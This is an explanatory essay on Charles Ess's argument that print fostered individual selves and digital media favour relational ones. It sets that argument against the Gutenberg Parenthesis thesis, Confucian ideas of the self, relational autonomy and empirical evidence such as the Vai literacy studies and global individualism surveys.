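# Charles Ess on digital Bildung, the relational self and the shift from print to digital media

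## Ess and the ideas he starts from

Charles Ess is a philosopher and media scholar, now professor emeritus at the University of Oslo, who writes about how everyday communication technology affects people's sense of who they are. He holds that the habits of reading and writing that developed with the printed book helped form the independent, self-governing individual on whom liberal democracy depends. He thinks digital media favour a self that consists more of its relationships, and he hopes education will preserve some of what people learned from print.

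Ess came to this question through ethics. He taught philosophy and religion at Drury University in Missouri, then media studies at Aarhus and Oslo, according to C4TBH (2012), a research centre that hosted one of his lectures. He chaired the first ethics committee of the international association of internet researchers and was the main author of its first guidelines, which advise scholars on studying people online. With Fay Sudweeks he founded a conference series on how attitudes to communication technology differ between cultures. Digital media ethics combines these interests. In *Digital Media Ethics*, Ess (2017) described the field as an ethics "for the rest of us", meaning everyone who carries a phone, whereas computer ethics had mainly served professionals. He noted there that cultures disagree about privacy partly because they disagree about what a person is. This disagreement also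 affects research ethics, because the standard protections for human subjects are based on the idea of a person who reasons and decides alone.

Ess also belonged to the group that wrote the Onlife Manifesto, a short statement on living with digital technology. The European Commission's department for communications networks convened the group. Its chairman, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had coined "onlife" for a condition in which it no longer makes sense to ask whether someone is online or offline. The group released the text in Brussels in February 2013, as Floridi recounts in *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015), which collects it with essays by the members. The Manifesto urges policy-makers to stop picturing the self as rational and disembodied and to think of people as both relational and free. Ess agreed with much of that, but in his own essay in the book he uses the terms of medium theory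 to raise a worry about what might be lost in this change of view.

### From speech to print, and partly back

Medium theory is the view that the dominant medium of an age shapes thought, selfhood and society, whatever content it carries. Ess and Fossheim, in *Personal Data* (2013), trace it to the Canadians Marshall McLuhan and Harold Innis, the printing historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, and the American Jesuit and literary scholar Walter Ong. The linguist Naomi Baron later helped extend it to networked media. McLuhan supplied the basic mechanism, in which people make tools that extend their powers, using the tools changes the people, and the changed people then make different tools.

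Ess relies on the history in Ong's *Orality and Literacy* (1982). In a society without writing, people keep only the knowledge they can remember and repeat, so they store it in proverbs, stories and recitation. They learn it in company, because speech needs a listener within earshot. People who grow up this way learn who they are from kin, elders and neighbours, so medium theorists associate orality with a relational self.

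Writing lets words exist apart from the speaker. A reader can return to a passage, compare it with another and argue with an author who is absent or dead. A writer can work alone and then examine her own thoughts almost as if they were someone else's. But manuscripts were scarce and people often read them aloud to one another, so much of the old sociability survived for a long time.

Print brought small, cheap books to large numbers of people, who could read silently and form opinions alone. Since every copy of an edition carried the same words, a text came to look like a finished object that any reader could check. Authorship also became private. Storytellers had reworked what everybody knew, but now a named person composed a work and came to own it. Ess calls this combination literacy-print and dates it from about 1453. He and Fossheim associate it with the rational, autonomous self of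 John Locke and Immanuel Kant.

The telephone, radio and television then brought a speech-like form of communication that Ong called secondary orality. He thought it revived some of the older togetherness, because listening turns separate people into an audience. But Armour's glossary entry *Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2026) quotes him describing it as more deliberate and self-conscious than the old orality, and as "based permanently on the use of writing and print", since people need both to build and run the equipment. Medium theorists expect the self to become more relational again with secondary orality.

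Ong was writing before the web, and his account fits digital life imperfectly because much online talk is typed and then read silently, often alone. Ess and Fossheim allow for this by speaking of secondary orality "(and secondary textuality)". But if solitary silent reading helped to make people individuals, reading a text message should have a little of the same effect. The difference between print and digital media would then have to lie in something else, such as the speed of the exchange or the constant presence of an audience.

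Ess and Fossheim claim "correlation only" between medium and self. They reject any account in which print by itself produced individuals and then democracies, and they note that industrial wealth also contributed by giving ordinary people rooms of their own. But in the same paper they use mildly causal language, writing that literacy-print "facilitates" one kind of self and secondary orality "fosters" another.

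### The Gutenberg Parenthesis

In 2007 two literary scholars at the University of Southern Denmark, Lars Ole Sauerberg and Thomas Pettitt, summed up this history in their thesis of the Gutenberg Parenthesis, which holds that the age of print was an interruption between an oral past and a digital present that resembles it. In *The Encyclopedia and the Gutenberg Parenthesis*, Sauerberg dates the interruption from roughly 1500 to 2000 and argues that print altered "the very nature of cognition" as well as the look and reach of texts.

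Sauerberg's test case is the encyclopedia. A household with a printed set had all available knowledge in its bookcase, in gold-embossed volumes. Readers had to get up, fetch a volume and turn the pages, and this small effort made knowledge feel solid and separate from whatever had prompted the question. Boards of editors and lists of universities gave the contents authority, although the cheaper *Everyman's Encyclopedia* left its articles unsigned and, Sauerberg suspects, many owners trusted it for its physical presence alone. Online, users look things up in the middle of other tasks and have to judge a source while using it. Authority passes to people who can recombine changing material. Sauerberg sees this as arguably a return to medieval and Renaissance thought, in which creating meant re-forming existing material through memory and imagination.

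The paper is about texts and the trust people place in them, and it hardly discusses selves. Sauerberg argues that print widened access to texts as well as closing them off, because it ended the privilege of the few who had made and read manuscripts. This matters for any argument about equality, since ordinary people got hold of books during the print era. Armour's simpler summary, that print made information private and closed and digitisation opened it up again, leaves this out.

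Pettitt became the thesis's main publicist. In 2010 Nieman Lab's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* presented his version, in which the web is slowly bringing back a culture of conversation and gossip. Three years later, in *The Privacy Parenthesis*, Pettitt extended the idea from texts to people. He associated *homo clausus*, the enclosed person, with the book and *homo conexus*, the connected person, with networks. If the thesis is right, *homo conexus* belongs to the centuries before print as well as the decades after it.

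| | Enclosed person | Connected person |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | private or public | more or less |
| Personhood | inward autonomy | external affinity |
| The body | envelopes | limbs and joints |
| Space | enclosures | avenues and junctions |
| Social life | member of communities | connected to networks |
| What comes naturally | privacy | honour |

Pettitt argues that media affect privacy both directly and indirectly. A particular device can directly make it easier or harder to keep something to oneself, as a book does when its owner reads it behind a closed door. Most of his argument depends on the indirect effect. People who live among bound volumes and finished works get used to things that have an inside and an outside. They come to see their bodies as containers, their surroundings as enclosed spaces and their societies as groups with members and non-members, so a private inner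 life seems obvious to them. People who live among links and retellings get used to joints and junctions instead, and look for a person's identity in what the person is attached to.

The last row of the table shows how far Pettitt takes this. Privacy is natural to the enclosed person and "inconceivable" for the connected one, and the reverse is true of honour. The pairing makes some sense, since honour depends on how others see a person, while privacy requires being out of their sight. Still, "inconceivable" is a very strong word. The indirect route also relies heavily on a likeness between a book's covers and a person's skin, which does not show whether there was any influence or which way it ran. People who already valued privacy may have been the ones who wanted books to read alone.

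### Two selves and one diagnosis

Ess himself contrasts the individual self with the relational self. The individual self is separate, rational and self-governing before it enters into any relationship. Ess and Fossheim borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's description of this self as "punctual", a bare point of reason and will disengaged from its surroundings. The relational self consists of its relationships with family, community and others. To describe it, they quote Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher who revived the study of the virtues: "I am someone's son or daughter, someone else's cousin or uncle". MacIntyre thinks these roles partly determine what is good for a person.

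Suppose a woman learns that she has cancer, and her relatives wonder whom to tell. If she is an individual self, that is her decision, and a well-meaning daughter who tells an uncle without asking still wrongs her. If she is a relational self, the illness has happened to the family. Her husband and the daughter who will nurse her have a say in who hears of it, an outsider who gossips wrongs all of them, and the mother may herself be at fault if she hides the diagnosis from them. The relational arrangement is often warmer, but someone has to settle disagreements within the family, and in many families that has been the eldest man.

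Ess thinks a person can be partly individual and partly relational. In the abstract of his 2012 lecture for C4TBH, he placed selves on continua from individual to relational and from rational to emotive. He uses the term "hybrid self" for a self that is largely relational but keeps some autonomy and privacy. In the example, the mother would listen to her family and take their stake in the matter seriously, but make the final decision herself.

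### Bildung, virtue and practical wisdom

The remaining terms concern how people learn to handle such a situation well. *Bildung* is the German tradition of education as the formation of a whole person capable of judgment and self-government. Digital Bildung is that formation for a life among digital media, as distinct from training in how to use digital tools. The daughter may know how to use every application on her phone and still not know whether to post about her mother's illness.

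In virtue ethics, a virtue is a capacity that a person builds through practice and needs for a good life. Its central question is which capacities these are, whereas other theories start from duties or consequences. Ess (2025), in *We Fall in Love With the Technologies of Our Enslavement*, counts empathy, moral judgment and the capacity to learn among them. He takes from Aristotle the view that people live within ethical customs from birth and have a potential for moral insight that develops only through use. Among modern writers he singles out Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about computing machinery in the 1950s and understood liberty as each person's freedom to develop "the full measure of the human possibilities embodied in him". That phrase would also serve as a definition of Bildung.

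Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the capacity to judge well in particular situations and to correct one's own judgment. The daughter has no rule for when to speak, to whom, or in what tone. She has to decide based on the particular mother and uncle involved, and if she gets it wrong, she has to notice and do better next time.

### What Ess takes from whom

Pettitt's two types closely resemble Ess's two selves, but Ess's essay in the Onlife volume draws on other sources. It uses McLuhan's principle about tools, Ong's secondary orality and a phrase from Michel Foucault, and its bibliography lists neither Sauerberg nor Pettitt. Ess and Fossheim work from McLuhan, Innis, Eisenstein, Ong and Baron, and a University of Bergen notice for an earlier lecture by Ess gives the same five names. The resemblance comes from a shared source, since Sauerberg also starts from Ong. Ess's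 case therefore does not depend on the Parenthesis, though an objection to Ong would weaken both.

Ess broadly agrees with Pettitt that electronic media bring back something of the selves that came before print, but he disagrees about how complete the return is. Pettitt's image of a closing bracket suggests that print is over. Ess understands secondary orality as a mixture of speech with literacy and print, so the older skills are still present in it and people can strengthen them or let them go. The two also use the phrase "networked self" differently. Pettitt means the opposite of the enclosed person, whereas Ess and Fossheim, who take the term from research on internet users, call such a self recognisably individual. Ess and Fossheim also deny that valuing privacy and being a modern individual logically imply each other, since some religious practices prize seclusion without any such individualism,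 a combination that should hardly exist on Pettitt's scheme. Ess and Pettitt differ in mood as well. MIT News noted of a talk Pettitt gave at MIT that he "finds an upside" in the return.

Ess takes from Foucault an idea that neither Ong nor McLuhan offers, the "technology of the self", meaning a practice through which people deliberately work on themselves. Ess applies the phrase to writing. If writing is such a practice, people can choose to continue it and schools can choose to teach it, whereas there would be little point in advising anyone to keep writing by hand if media only shaped people without their awareness. But Foucault's idea does not explain how writing helps form modern democratic citizens, as Ess wants it to. Foucault drew his examples largely from Greek and Roman letter-writers and early Christian monks, who examined themselves on papyrus, wax and parchment more than a thousand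 years before Gutenberg and did not become such citizens by doing so. Ess has to return to the history of print to connect writing with that particular kind of self.

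## Ess's argument that digital media favour relational selves

In his chapter for Floridi's volume, Ess tries to connect writing with the democratic citizen. His argument, which covers some twenty pages of philosophy and internet research, can be summarized in six steps.

1. Writing is a technology of the self, through which people train themselves to reason and decide on their own.
2. Print and mass literacy gave this training to large populations, and the individual self became common.
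3. That self "both justifies and requires" liberal democracy. People who can govern themselves have a claim to share in governing their country, and they need a state that protects their privacy and treats them as equals.
4. Electric media, and digital media in particular, favour a self that is more relational and perhaps more emotive.
5. In the past, relational selves have gone together with hierarchy and undemocratic government.
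6. If the relational self takes the place of the individual one, equality is at risk, including equality between men and women. Societies that want to keep it must therefore keep up the skills of literacy-print.

Ess concludes that societies still have a choice. He thinks people can cultivate reading and writing without neglecting digital skills, and he sees danger only if the newer skills "eclipse" the older ones. But this advice depends on a causal link, and he usually claims only correlations. If literacy and equality merely happened to rise together, teaching more people to write well would do nothing for equality.

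Ess begins with a sense of "relational" that applies to everybody. He draws on phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. He quotes the American phenomenologist Maurice Natanson, who compared a person's bond with the world to a lover's bond with the beloved, rather than to a bearing's place in a motor. If Natanson is right, a merchant reading alone in 1650 was as relational as a teenager with a phone, and digital media cannot have made anyone relational. Ess's argument is about a change in how far people think of themselves as individuals and arrange their lives accordingly, and he usually speaks of a shift in "emphases". He also insists that each person keeps a single identity, anchored in one body, both online and offline.

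### What people keep private

Ess's evidence for the shift comes mostly from privacy. Individual selves would want a private space of their own, while relational selves would want one they share with people close to them. He thinks young people in the West are moving towards shared privacy. They post intimate things for a circle of acquaintances and copy music and films with little regard for exclusive ownership. He also cites the Pirate Party, a political movement that attacks copyright law on much the same grounds.

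Internet researchers had already described online spaces that are neither private nor fully public. In 2002 Elizabeth Bassett and Kate O'Riordan wrote about Gaygirls.com, where women discussed things they said they would not tell their families. Bassett and O'Riordan called this "partial privacy", and they thought the women's sense of control over the space was partly an illusion. It is a slightly odd example for Ess, since the women were keeping secrets from their relatives, and the many relationships they did have were ones they had chosen.

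For a theory of such spaces, Ess turns to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who defines privacy as a right to an appropriate flow of information. Which flows are appropriate depends on what people expect of one another in a given setting. A physician may pass details of a patient's symptoms to a specialist who is treating her, but he violates her privacy if he sells them to a drug company, even though selling information is normal in a marketplace. Ess likes this account because it builds on the idea that a person's roles and relationships are part of who she is. But the theory gives little evidence that selves have changed, because it is about which flows of information are right. Physicians also kept their patients' secrets long before the internet, and the patient in the example has a claim of her own against the physician.

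Ess finds a similar idea in the Danish and Norwegian word *intimsfære*, the intimate sphere, which covers a person's close relationships as well as the person. Under Norway's research ethics guidelines, researchers should protect both. A researcher who interviewed a woman about her cancer would also have to consider what the interview revealed about her husband and daughter. The guidelines date from 2006, before smartphones were common, so they are unlikely to be a response to social media. Norway and Denmark also apply strict European rules on personal data, which shows that a country can protect relationships and individuals together.

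Stine Lomborg's study of a prominent Danish blog, *Huskebloggen* ("The Memory Blog"), comes closest to showing a relational self at work online. Lomborg looked at phatic communication, remarks that keep people in touch more than they inform, such as a word of sympathy under a post. The blogger could tell from such remarks that readers were listening and cared, and the remarks made the blog feel like a personal space. The blogger and readers felt some pressure to reveal intimate things, because that is how relationships develop, but they also observed a norm against prying. Lomborg compares this to the "sociable self" of the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that people in company stress what they have in common and avoid subjects that might spoil the conversation. But a single blog cannot show a trend, and a blogger who decides what to tell and what to hold back uses a good deal of individual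 judgment.

Ess also reports a shift in the opposite direction in Asia. Young people in Japan and Thailand have begun to demand individual privacy, and in China privacy, once considered faintly shameful, is now considered good and protected by law. He takes this as a sign that East and West may be converging. This complicates his fourth step, though, because these young people use much the same technology as their Western contemporaries. Perhaps they started from a much more relational position, or perhaps growing wealth and education made them more individualistic. In either case, something other than the medium also influences whether people become more relational or more individualistic.

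### Hybrid selves and small-scale politics

The Danish blogger and her readers share a great deal but still keep something to themselves. Ess thinks they may be examples of a hybrid self, and he hopes such selves can sustain democracy. He finds support in the media scholar Maria Bakardjieva, who coined the term "subactivism" for political activity within private life. Bakardjieva studied everyday conversations, whereas earlier writers had expected the internet to bring either a grand public debate or total surveillance.

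Suppose a mother tells an online parents' group how badly her son's school deals with his disability, without campaigning for anything. Other parents describe similar experiences, and she starts to see her trouble as an injustice rather than bad luck. Nothing more may come of it, but if the school then decides to close its special-needs class, the parents can turn their existing group into a protest within days. Bakardjieva calls decisions like this "trigger events". She thinks people's capacity for public politics grows out of these private exchanges, in which they gain the power "to be the person that they want to be" by standards they have chosen for themselves.

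That phrase matters to Ess because it describes individual autonomy within a life full of relationships. The mother decides what to tell the group and what to keep back, and this control over her own story protects her agency. So relational life online leaves room for democracy, at least on a local scale, as Ess says. It supports his argument less on equality, because a group of men who persuade one another that women have too many rights would also count as subactivists under Bakardjieva's definition.

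Ess addresses this problem with the sociologist Anthony Giddens's distinction between emancipatory politics and life politics, which he takes from Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher who has compared Western and Confucian ideas of the self. Emancipatory politics aims to free people from exploitation, inequality and oppression, for example through a campaign for equal pay. Life politics is about how to live, with authenticity and diversity as its values. A couple practise it when they decide to share housework in a way that suits them both. Ess asks whether life politics builds on the older emancipatory politics or replaces it. The couple can negotiate freely if the wife already has her own income and legal rights. If people lose interest in defending those rights, her negotiating position gets worse, even if the couple value authenticity in their marriage.

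### The small self and the great self

Ess turns to Confucian societies to see what democracy might look like among relational selves, again relying on Wong. In Wong's account, Confucian thought starts from a family whose members differ in rank, and its leading virtue is filial piety, the respect that children owe their parents. The family is the model for the state. A ruler looks after the people as a father looks after his children, and the people's virtues serve to maintain harmony. Privacy belongs mainly to the family, which keeps its affairs from the rest of society.

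Contact with the West led this tradition to see each person as having a small self, which pursues its own interests much as a Western individual does, and a great self, which is concerned with the good of the country. The small self is legitimate, but it has to yield when the two conflict. Suppose a woman wants to publish a complaint about local officials, and the authorities decide that it would disturb public harmony. Her wish to speak out belongs to her small self. If she identifies with her great self, she will withdraw the complaint and regard doing so as a virtue.

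Wong studied Communist Party documents and official newspaper articles about the Chinese internet, in which officials value citizens' comments largely as a way for the government to learn what people want. Wong thinks some free expression and a good deal of free trade can survive under this approach. Ess reports Wong's conclusion that equality between individuals and between the sexes cannot survive, because the people as a whole remain subordinate to the government. Ess infers that hybrid selves may be enough for some democratic processes but not for equality. He uses Confucian societies to show what might happen in the West if life politics replaced emancipatory politics, and adds that he does not consider these societies deficient.

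### Relationships or rank?

The step from relational selves to inequality is the weakest in Ess's argument. In the Confucian case, people understand themselves through their relationships, and those relationships also place father above son, husband above wife and ruler above subject. This ranking is enough to explain why women lack equality. To show that relational selfhood also threatens equality, Ess would need a case in which people have relational selves but are not ranked in this way.

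In several examples from Ess's own chapter, selves are thoroughly relational, and treating the other as an equal is part of the relationship. Danes and Norwegians speak of an intimate sphere that families share, and their countries are among the most equal in the world. Ess also cites the philosopher Sara Ruddick, who argued that sexual experiences in which people are fully present in their bodies encourage mutual respect and the norm of equality. And he quotes Thomas McCarthy's account of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people form their identities through "relations of mutual recognition" and so become vulnerable to one another. They therefore need guarantees that protect each person as well as the relationships between them.

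The historical correlation has exceptions too. In a footnote, Ess thanks the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for references that revise the usual picture of power in stateless societies. Anthropologists have described hunter-gatherer bands that had no writing, shared their meat and ridiculed anyone who tried to give orders. Oral societies with kings and landlords were certainly unequal, but that may be due to the kings and landlords rather than the lack of writing. Print also did not bring women equality quickly. Kant, one of Ess's main examples of a thinker of the autonomous self, denied women active citizenship, and Norwegian women could not vote in national elections on the same terms as men until 1913, some 460 years after Ess's starting date for literacy-print. Ess could fairly reply that books, pamphlets and newspapers helped women eventually win the vote, but individual selfhood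 still coexisted with male rule for a very long time.

China is also a poor representative of Confucian societies. Its government is a one-party state with its own reasons to praise harmony, while Taiwan and South Korea share much of the Confucian heritage and hold competitive elections. The philosopher Tan Sor-hoon, whose views the NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences has summarised, notes that Confucianism values certain forms of equality despite its historical association with hierarchy. By Confucian standards, a government is failing as long as some of its citizens are impoverished. However, Tan also says that Confucians distribute political power according to virtue, which people have unequally. Poor citizens therefore have a claim to help but not to an equal say in government. Baldwin Wong, another scholar of Confucian politics, wants them to have more say. He argues that Confucian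 democrats could use digital technology to widen participation, and that citizens would develop Confucian virtues by deliberating with people unlike themselves.

Pak-Hang Wong is less certain about equality than Ess's use of his work suggests. Ess quotes Mary Bockover, who holds that free expression, equality and free trade are incompatible with Confucian values. In *Confucian Social Media*, Wong finds "sufficient reason to question" that claim, since several philosophers have argued that the tradition can accommodate human rights. But he agrees with Bockover that Confucianism lacks a notion of personal and political autonomy.

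In the same article Wong argues that social media suit Confucian life badly. A Confucian needs to know whether she is speaking as a daughter, an employee or a friend, because each role requires different conduct. But her mother, her manager, her friends and people she cannot identify may all read what she posts online. Social media give her more relationships than ever but make it harder to know which role to play. This counts against Ess's analogy. If social media weaken the fixed roles on which Confucian hierarchy depends, the relational selves they favour may not bring that hierarchy with them.

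Part of Ess's worry is still justified. His egalitarian examples come largely from places where individuals already have firm rights. A Danish blogger can rely on data protection law and can close her blog, and the women on Gaygirls.com could confide in one another because each had some privacy from her family. A woman who understood herself only as a daughter and a wife would find it hard to object to what her father and husband expected of her. But the danger comes from losing the ability to stand apart from one's relationships, and people can value their relationships more without losing that ability.

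### From the smeared-out self to relational autonomy

Ess's view of the relational self has changed. He made an early version of the argument in a conference paper on the embodied self, published in 2010 in *NordMedia 2009*, a special issue of *Nordicom Review*. There he described a "smeared-out self", spread across text messages, social networking sites, microblogs and email. Such a self has hundreds or even thousands of potential relationships and takes them up one at a time. Ess already feared that a society without the skills of literacy and print might return to authoritarian rule, and wanted digital media to complement those skills. But he also expected individual and relational selves to blend, and Wong counts him among the more optimistic writers on the subject.

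Two years later, in *At the intersections between internet studies and philosophy*, Ess introduced a collection of articles on personal identity and drew from them an account of what holds a self together, emphasising the body and the continuity between life online and offline. By the 2015 chapter, he had replaced the smeared-out self with one embodied person whose emphasis was shifting towards relationships, and had made gender equality a central concern. He also mentioned relational autonomy in passing, citing the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, as a sign that Eastern and Western ideas of the self might be converging. He relied on the concept much more in later work.

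Relational autonomy is self-government that relationships make possible and sustain. A child learns to make up her mind because adults ask what she thinks and take the answer seriously. An adult whom nobody believes may come to distrust her own judgment. In the earlier example of the mother with cancer, suppose one daughter finds out about the treatments, drives her to a second appointment and accepts her decision. A son talks to the doctors behind her back and tells them what she is allowed to know. The daughter strengthens her mother's autonomy and the son undermines it, though both may be equally close to her.

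Ess can therefore answer the objection about hierarchy by saying that equality depends on the kind of relationships people have, and that a relational self can be the equal of any other. But if relationships can support autonomy, he has to concede that a more relational self is no longer a warning sign in itself, and that the fifth step applies only to relationships that subordinate people. Literacy also becomes one of several supports for autonomy, alongside legal rights, an income of one's own and parents who listen. Ess wrote in 2015 that people who do not want to put equality at risk "must" keep up literacy-print, but once he relies on relational autonomy, he can say only that literacy helps.

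Relational autonomy also raises a problem when a woman whose family taught her to defer to her husband sincerely approves of deferring. Philosophers disagree about whether she is autonomous. If her approval is enough, relational autonomy does little to protect equality between the sexes. If she must also be able to question what her family taught her, she needs much the same independence of mind that Ess credits to the individual self. The foreword to the third edition of *Digital Media Ethics* (2020) praises Ess for a pluralism "without the bitter aftertaste of some crypto-relativism". A pluralist of that kind can accept many ways of running a family, but he must insist that people be able to question them if he wants to object when a wife has no say in hers.

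## Those who welcome the relational self and those who doubt that media create it

The Onlife Manifesto, which Ess helped to write and which appears in Floridi's volume, is more hopeful than he is about combining close relationships with independence of mind. It starts from a contradiction in how modern societies think about people. In politics they take the self to be free, meaning rational, well informed and disconnected from others, while in science they take it to be an object whose behaviour they can predict and influence. The Manifesto replies that freedom "does not occur in a vacuum". People choose among possibilities that other people, technology and nature give them, so policy should assume an "inherently relational free self".

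This would affect privacy rules, for example. A law written for disconnected reasoners gives each user a long notice and an "agree" button, and treats the click as a free decision. The group supports informed choice, but it also wants default settings that protect people's attention, which they need for language, empathy and collaboration. It adds that everyone needs shelter from the public gaze as well as exposure to it. Ess could accept all of this. However, the Manifesto proposes how governments should think of citizens, and it offers little help to a woman whose relationships make her unfree.

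The American psychologist Kenneth Gergen's account of the self suggests an answer. In *Relational Being* (2009), he argues that relationships come before the self, which is the point where many of them meet. Papacharissi (2012), in *Kenneth J. Gergen, Relational Being*, connects this to Gergen's earlier book *The Saturated Self*, in which media fill each person with other people's voices, which need not agree. This was partly a predicament, because people had to keep watching themselves to hold these voices together. In the later book, Gergen finds it liberating that a person has many relationships and can change them.

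Suppose a girl's father expects obedience, but her teacher asks for her opinion and her online friends have less strict fathers. She can use what she has learned from them to question him without stepping outside all her relationships, and media that give her more relationships may help her do it. This is probably the best reply to Ess's fear about hierarchy. It works less well if everyone she knows agrees with her father. And if a self is the sum of its relationships, it is unclear who decides whose opinion to follow. Gergen understands autonomy as being at ease with one's relationships without depending on them, and Papacharissi compares this to the psychologist Sherry Turkle's advice that people must learn to be alone. Ess values reading and writing partly because they give people practice at being alone.

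### Who got to speak

Jeff Jarvis, an American journalism professor, has a more political reason to welcome the new media. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), named after the thesis that print was an interruption, he celebrates the end of the print age. Publishers Weekly quotes him describing the history of print as a story of "who held the power to speak and who didn't". He praises Twitter, TikTok and online communities for letting people whom the old media ignored make themselves heard.

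Jarvis dislikes the idea of a mass audience because it is a way of not understanding people "as communities and individuals", which is hardly praise for the relational self. Ess associates print with the individual because he thinks of a reader alone with a book, whereas Jarvis thinks of the people who could read a newspaper but never got to write in one. Both can be right about the same person. A Black woman in Alabama in 1950 could form her own opinion of the governor from what she read, but the white-owned papers would hardly have printed it. Print could make people independent as readers while leaving them very unequal as authors, and a fair comparison with digital media has to include that inequality.

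Jarvis also thinks that fears about new media repeat old panics, such as the complaints of several popes that print corrupted people. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of alarm, but it doesn't show that any particular alarm is false. Some of the early fears were also well founded, since print did help to break the Church's authority. Ess's own reply draws on Plato's *Phaedrus*. Jarvis is careful about prediction. Counting from the first commercial browser in 1994, he puts society at about 1480 in Gutenberg's era, long before the newspaper and the modern novel, and says that people still have time to make wise decisions.

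Ezra-Jackson (2025), an undergraduate half a century younger than the early web's pioneers, thinks that time has run out. *Spreadsheet Selves*, a half-comic essay for the online magazine The Hinternet, compares Jarvis to Gutenberg, who used his press to imitate the manuscripts he had grown up with. Ezra-Jackson thinks Jarvis is likewise defending the hobby blogs and forums of his own youth, whereas young people now mostly watch videos, many of them made by AI. The essay cites a figure of more than ninety per cent of time spent on Instagram. Jarvis admits in his book that his age may make him too optimistic. If Ezra-Jackson is right, this is also a difficulty for Ess. Watching one stranger's video after another is neither reading alone nor conversing with anybody, and it is hard to see why it should make a self more relational.

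### Which self the critics want to keep

Jarvis and Ezra-Jackson disagree about what people do online. Wong (2013), in *From Culture 2.0 to a Network State of Mind*, argues that much of the quarrel over digital media comes instead from different beliefs about the self. He read six popular writers on Web 2.0, the web of blogs, wikis and social networks, and asked what each had to believe about the self for their judgments to make sense.

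Andrew Keen attacked Web 2.0 for letting amateurs crowd out experts and people publish anonymously. These are serious faults if a person ought to be a disciplined reasoner who answers for what she writes. Wong, following Charles Taylor, calls such a person the disengaged self. Clay Shirky praised much the same developments. He liked that groups could organise without managers and that people could publish first and filter later, and he came close to making participation a duty. Wong thinks Shirky's view makes sense only for a "reflexive" self, which keeps revising itself and shares its decisions with the networks it belongs to.

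Nicholas Carr worried about the loss of deep reading, Turkle about the loss of emotional depth and Jaron Lanier about the loss of personal creativity. Wong sees all three as defending an expressive self, which has its own unique feelings and thoughts. Nick Bilton answered Carr that deep reading is one skill among many and that multitasking suits a world with more information. Wong concludes that critics of digital media tend to hold modern ideas of the self, while defenders tend to hold a late-modern one. He thinks the two sides will continue to fail to address each other's views until they discuss who people should be.

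Six popular writers are a small sample, and some of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether hyperlinks damage concentration. Wong's division also doesn't quite match Ess's. The reflexive self depends on its networks, but it chooses its own way of life and distrusts authority, so it is unlikely to defer to a father or a ruler. Wong still helps Ess by pointing out that the choice of a self depends partly on the kind of society people want. If democracy needs some of the skills of the modern self, as Ess believes, Shirky also has a reason to keep them, whichever self he prefers.

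### What reading did for the Vai

All of this assumes that media have a large effect on selves. The best-known evidence against large effects comes from the American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, who worked among the Vai of Liberia in the 1970s and published *The Psychology of Literacy* in 1981. Elsewhere, people usually learn to read at school, so researchers can't tell whether reading or schooling has changed them. The Vai have their own script, invented in the nineteenth century, which people learned from friends and relatives and used mainly for letters and records. Other Vai learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, some learned English at government schools, and many couldn't read at all.

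Scribner and Cole gave members of these groups tests of sorting, memory and logical reasoning. Readers of the Vai script did not generally do better than people who couldn't read, as they should have if writing by itself changed how people think. People who had been to English schools did better on several tests, especially at explaining their answers. The advantages of literacy without school were narrow and closely matched how people used it. Vai readers, who wrote letters to people far away, were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it, and at making sense of sentences broken up into syllables, which is how their script works. Qur'an students were better at recalling lists that grew by one word at a time, much as they had learned to recite verses.

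Robert Yagelski, who studies the teaching of writing, considers Scribner and Cole's study of the Vai perhaps the most compelling reply to Ong. In *Oral Vs. Literate Cultures* he reports that they set out to confirm the theory that literacy transforms thought, and found no "generalized changes in cognitive abilities". But they tested thinking, and a person might reason as before while coming to see herself as more separate from her family. The Vai also used their script for letters and did not have large numbers of cheap books. Ess could therefore say that print culture is different, but print culture also includes schools, publishers and time to read alone, and any of these may affect the self more than the printed page does. Yagelski denies that literacy caused the Western self, but still thinks writing contributed to it by changing how communication feels to the senses.

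### Favouring without forcing

Critics often accuse McLuhan and Ong of technological determinism, the view that technology changes society in its own direction, whatever people want. The history of printing counts against that view. Chinese printers were making books from carved blocks centuries before Gutenberg, and Korean printers were casting metal type by the fourteenth century, without Locke's kind of individual becoming common in either country. The effects of printing evidently depended a great deal on what people printed, for whom, and who controlled the presses.

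Ess answers that media favour certain kinds of self but leave people a choice. A phone makes it easy to tell twenty friends about a bad day and a little harder to think it over alone first. Nobody has to send the message, but if millions of people take the easier course every day, they may come to rely more on others to understand their own feelings. This kind of claim is reasonable, and the Manifesto makes a similar one, that technologies shape people while people shape technologies. But it risks becoming too vague to be proved wrong, because any rise in relational selves can be attributed to media and the absence of a rise to people's choices.

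Wong raises the opposite difficulty. The media scholar Mark Deuze argues that people now live in media rather than with them, so that media are part of the self. If so, a self that stands apart from its tools and decides how to use them may no longer be a plausible ideal, and Ess's plan to preserve its skills may come too late. Wong proposes combining particular values and skills from the modern self with newer ones, much as Ess does with his hybrid self. Ess's argument therefore works only if media influence the self enough to justify his worry, but not so much that his remedy cannot succeed.

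### Fifty years of surveys

Even the cautious claim that electronic media favour relational selves implies that people should have become less individualist as those media spread, unless something else had a stronger opposite effect. Henri Santos, Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann (2017), in *Global Increases in Individualism*, examined 51 years of data from 78 countries and found that most had become more individualist.

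They measured both practices and values, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*. For practices, they used household size, divorce rates and the share of people living alone. For values, they used surveys of how much people care about friends compared with family, whether they want children to learn independence, and whether they rank self-expression among their country's goals. Individualism rose by about 12 per cent worldwide between 1960 and 2011. Practices became notably more individualist in 34 of 41 countries, and values in 39 of 53. Practices became clearly less individualist in Cameroon, Malawi, Malaysia and Mali, as did values in Armenia, China, Croatia, Ukraine and Uruguay.

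Smartphones were still new in 2011, so these figures provide little evidence about social media. But Ess's argument covers electric media in general, and television reached most of the world during this period. In poorer countries, literacy was also spreading, which might have hidden television's effect, but that explanation is weaker for rich countries, where nearly everyone could already read.

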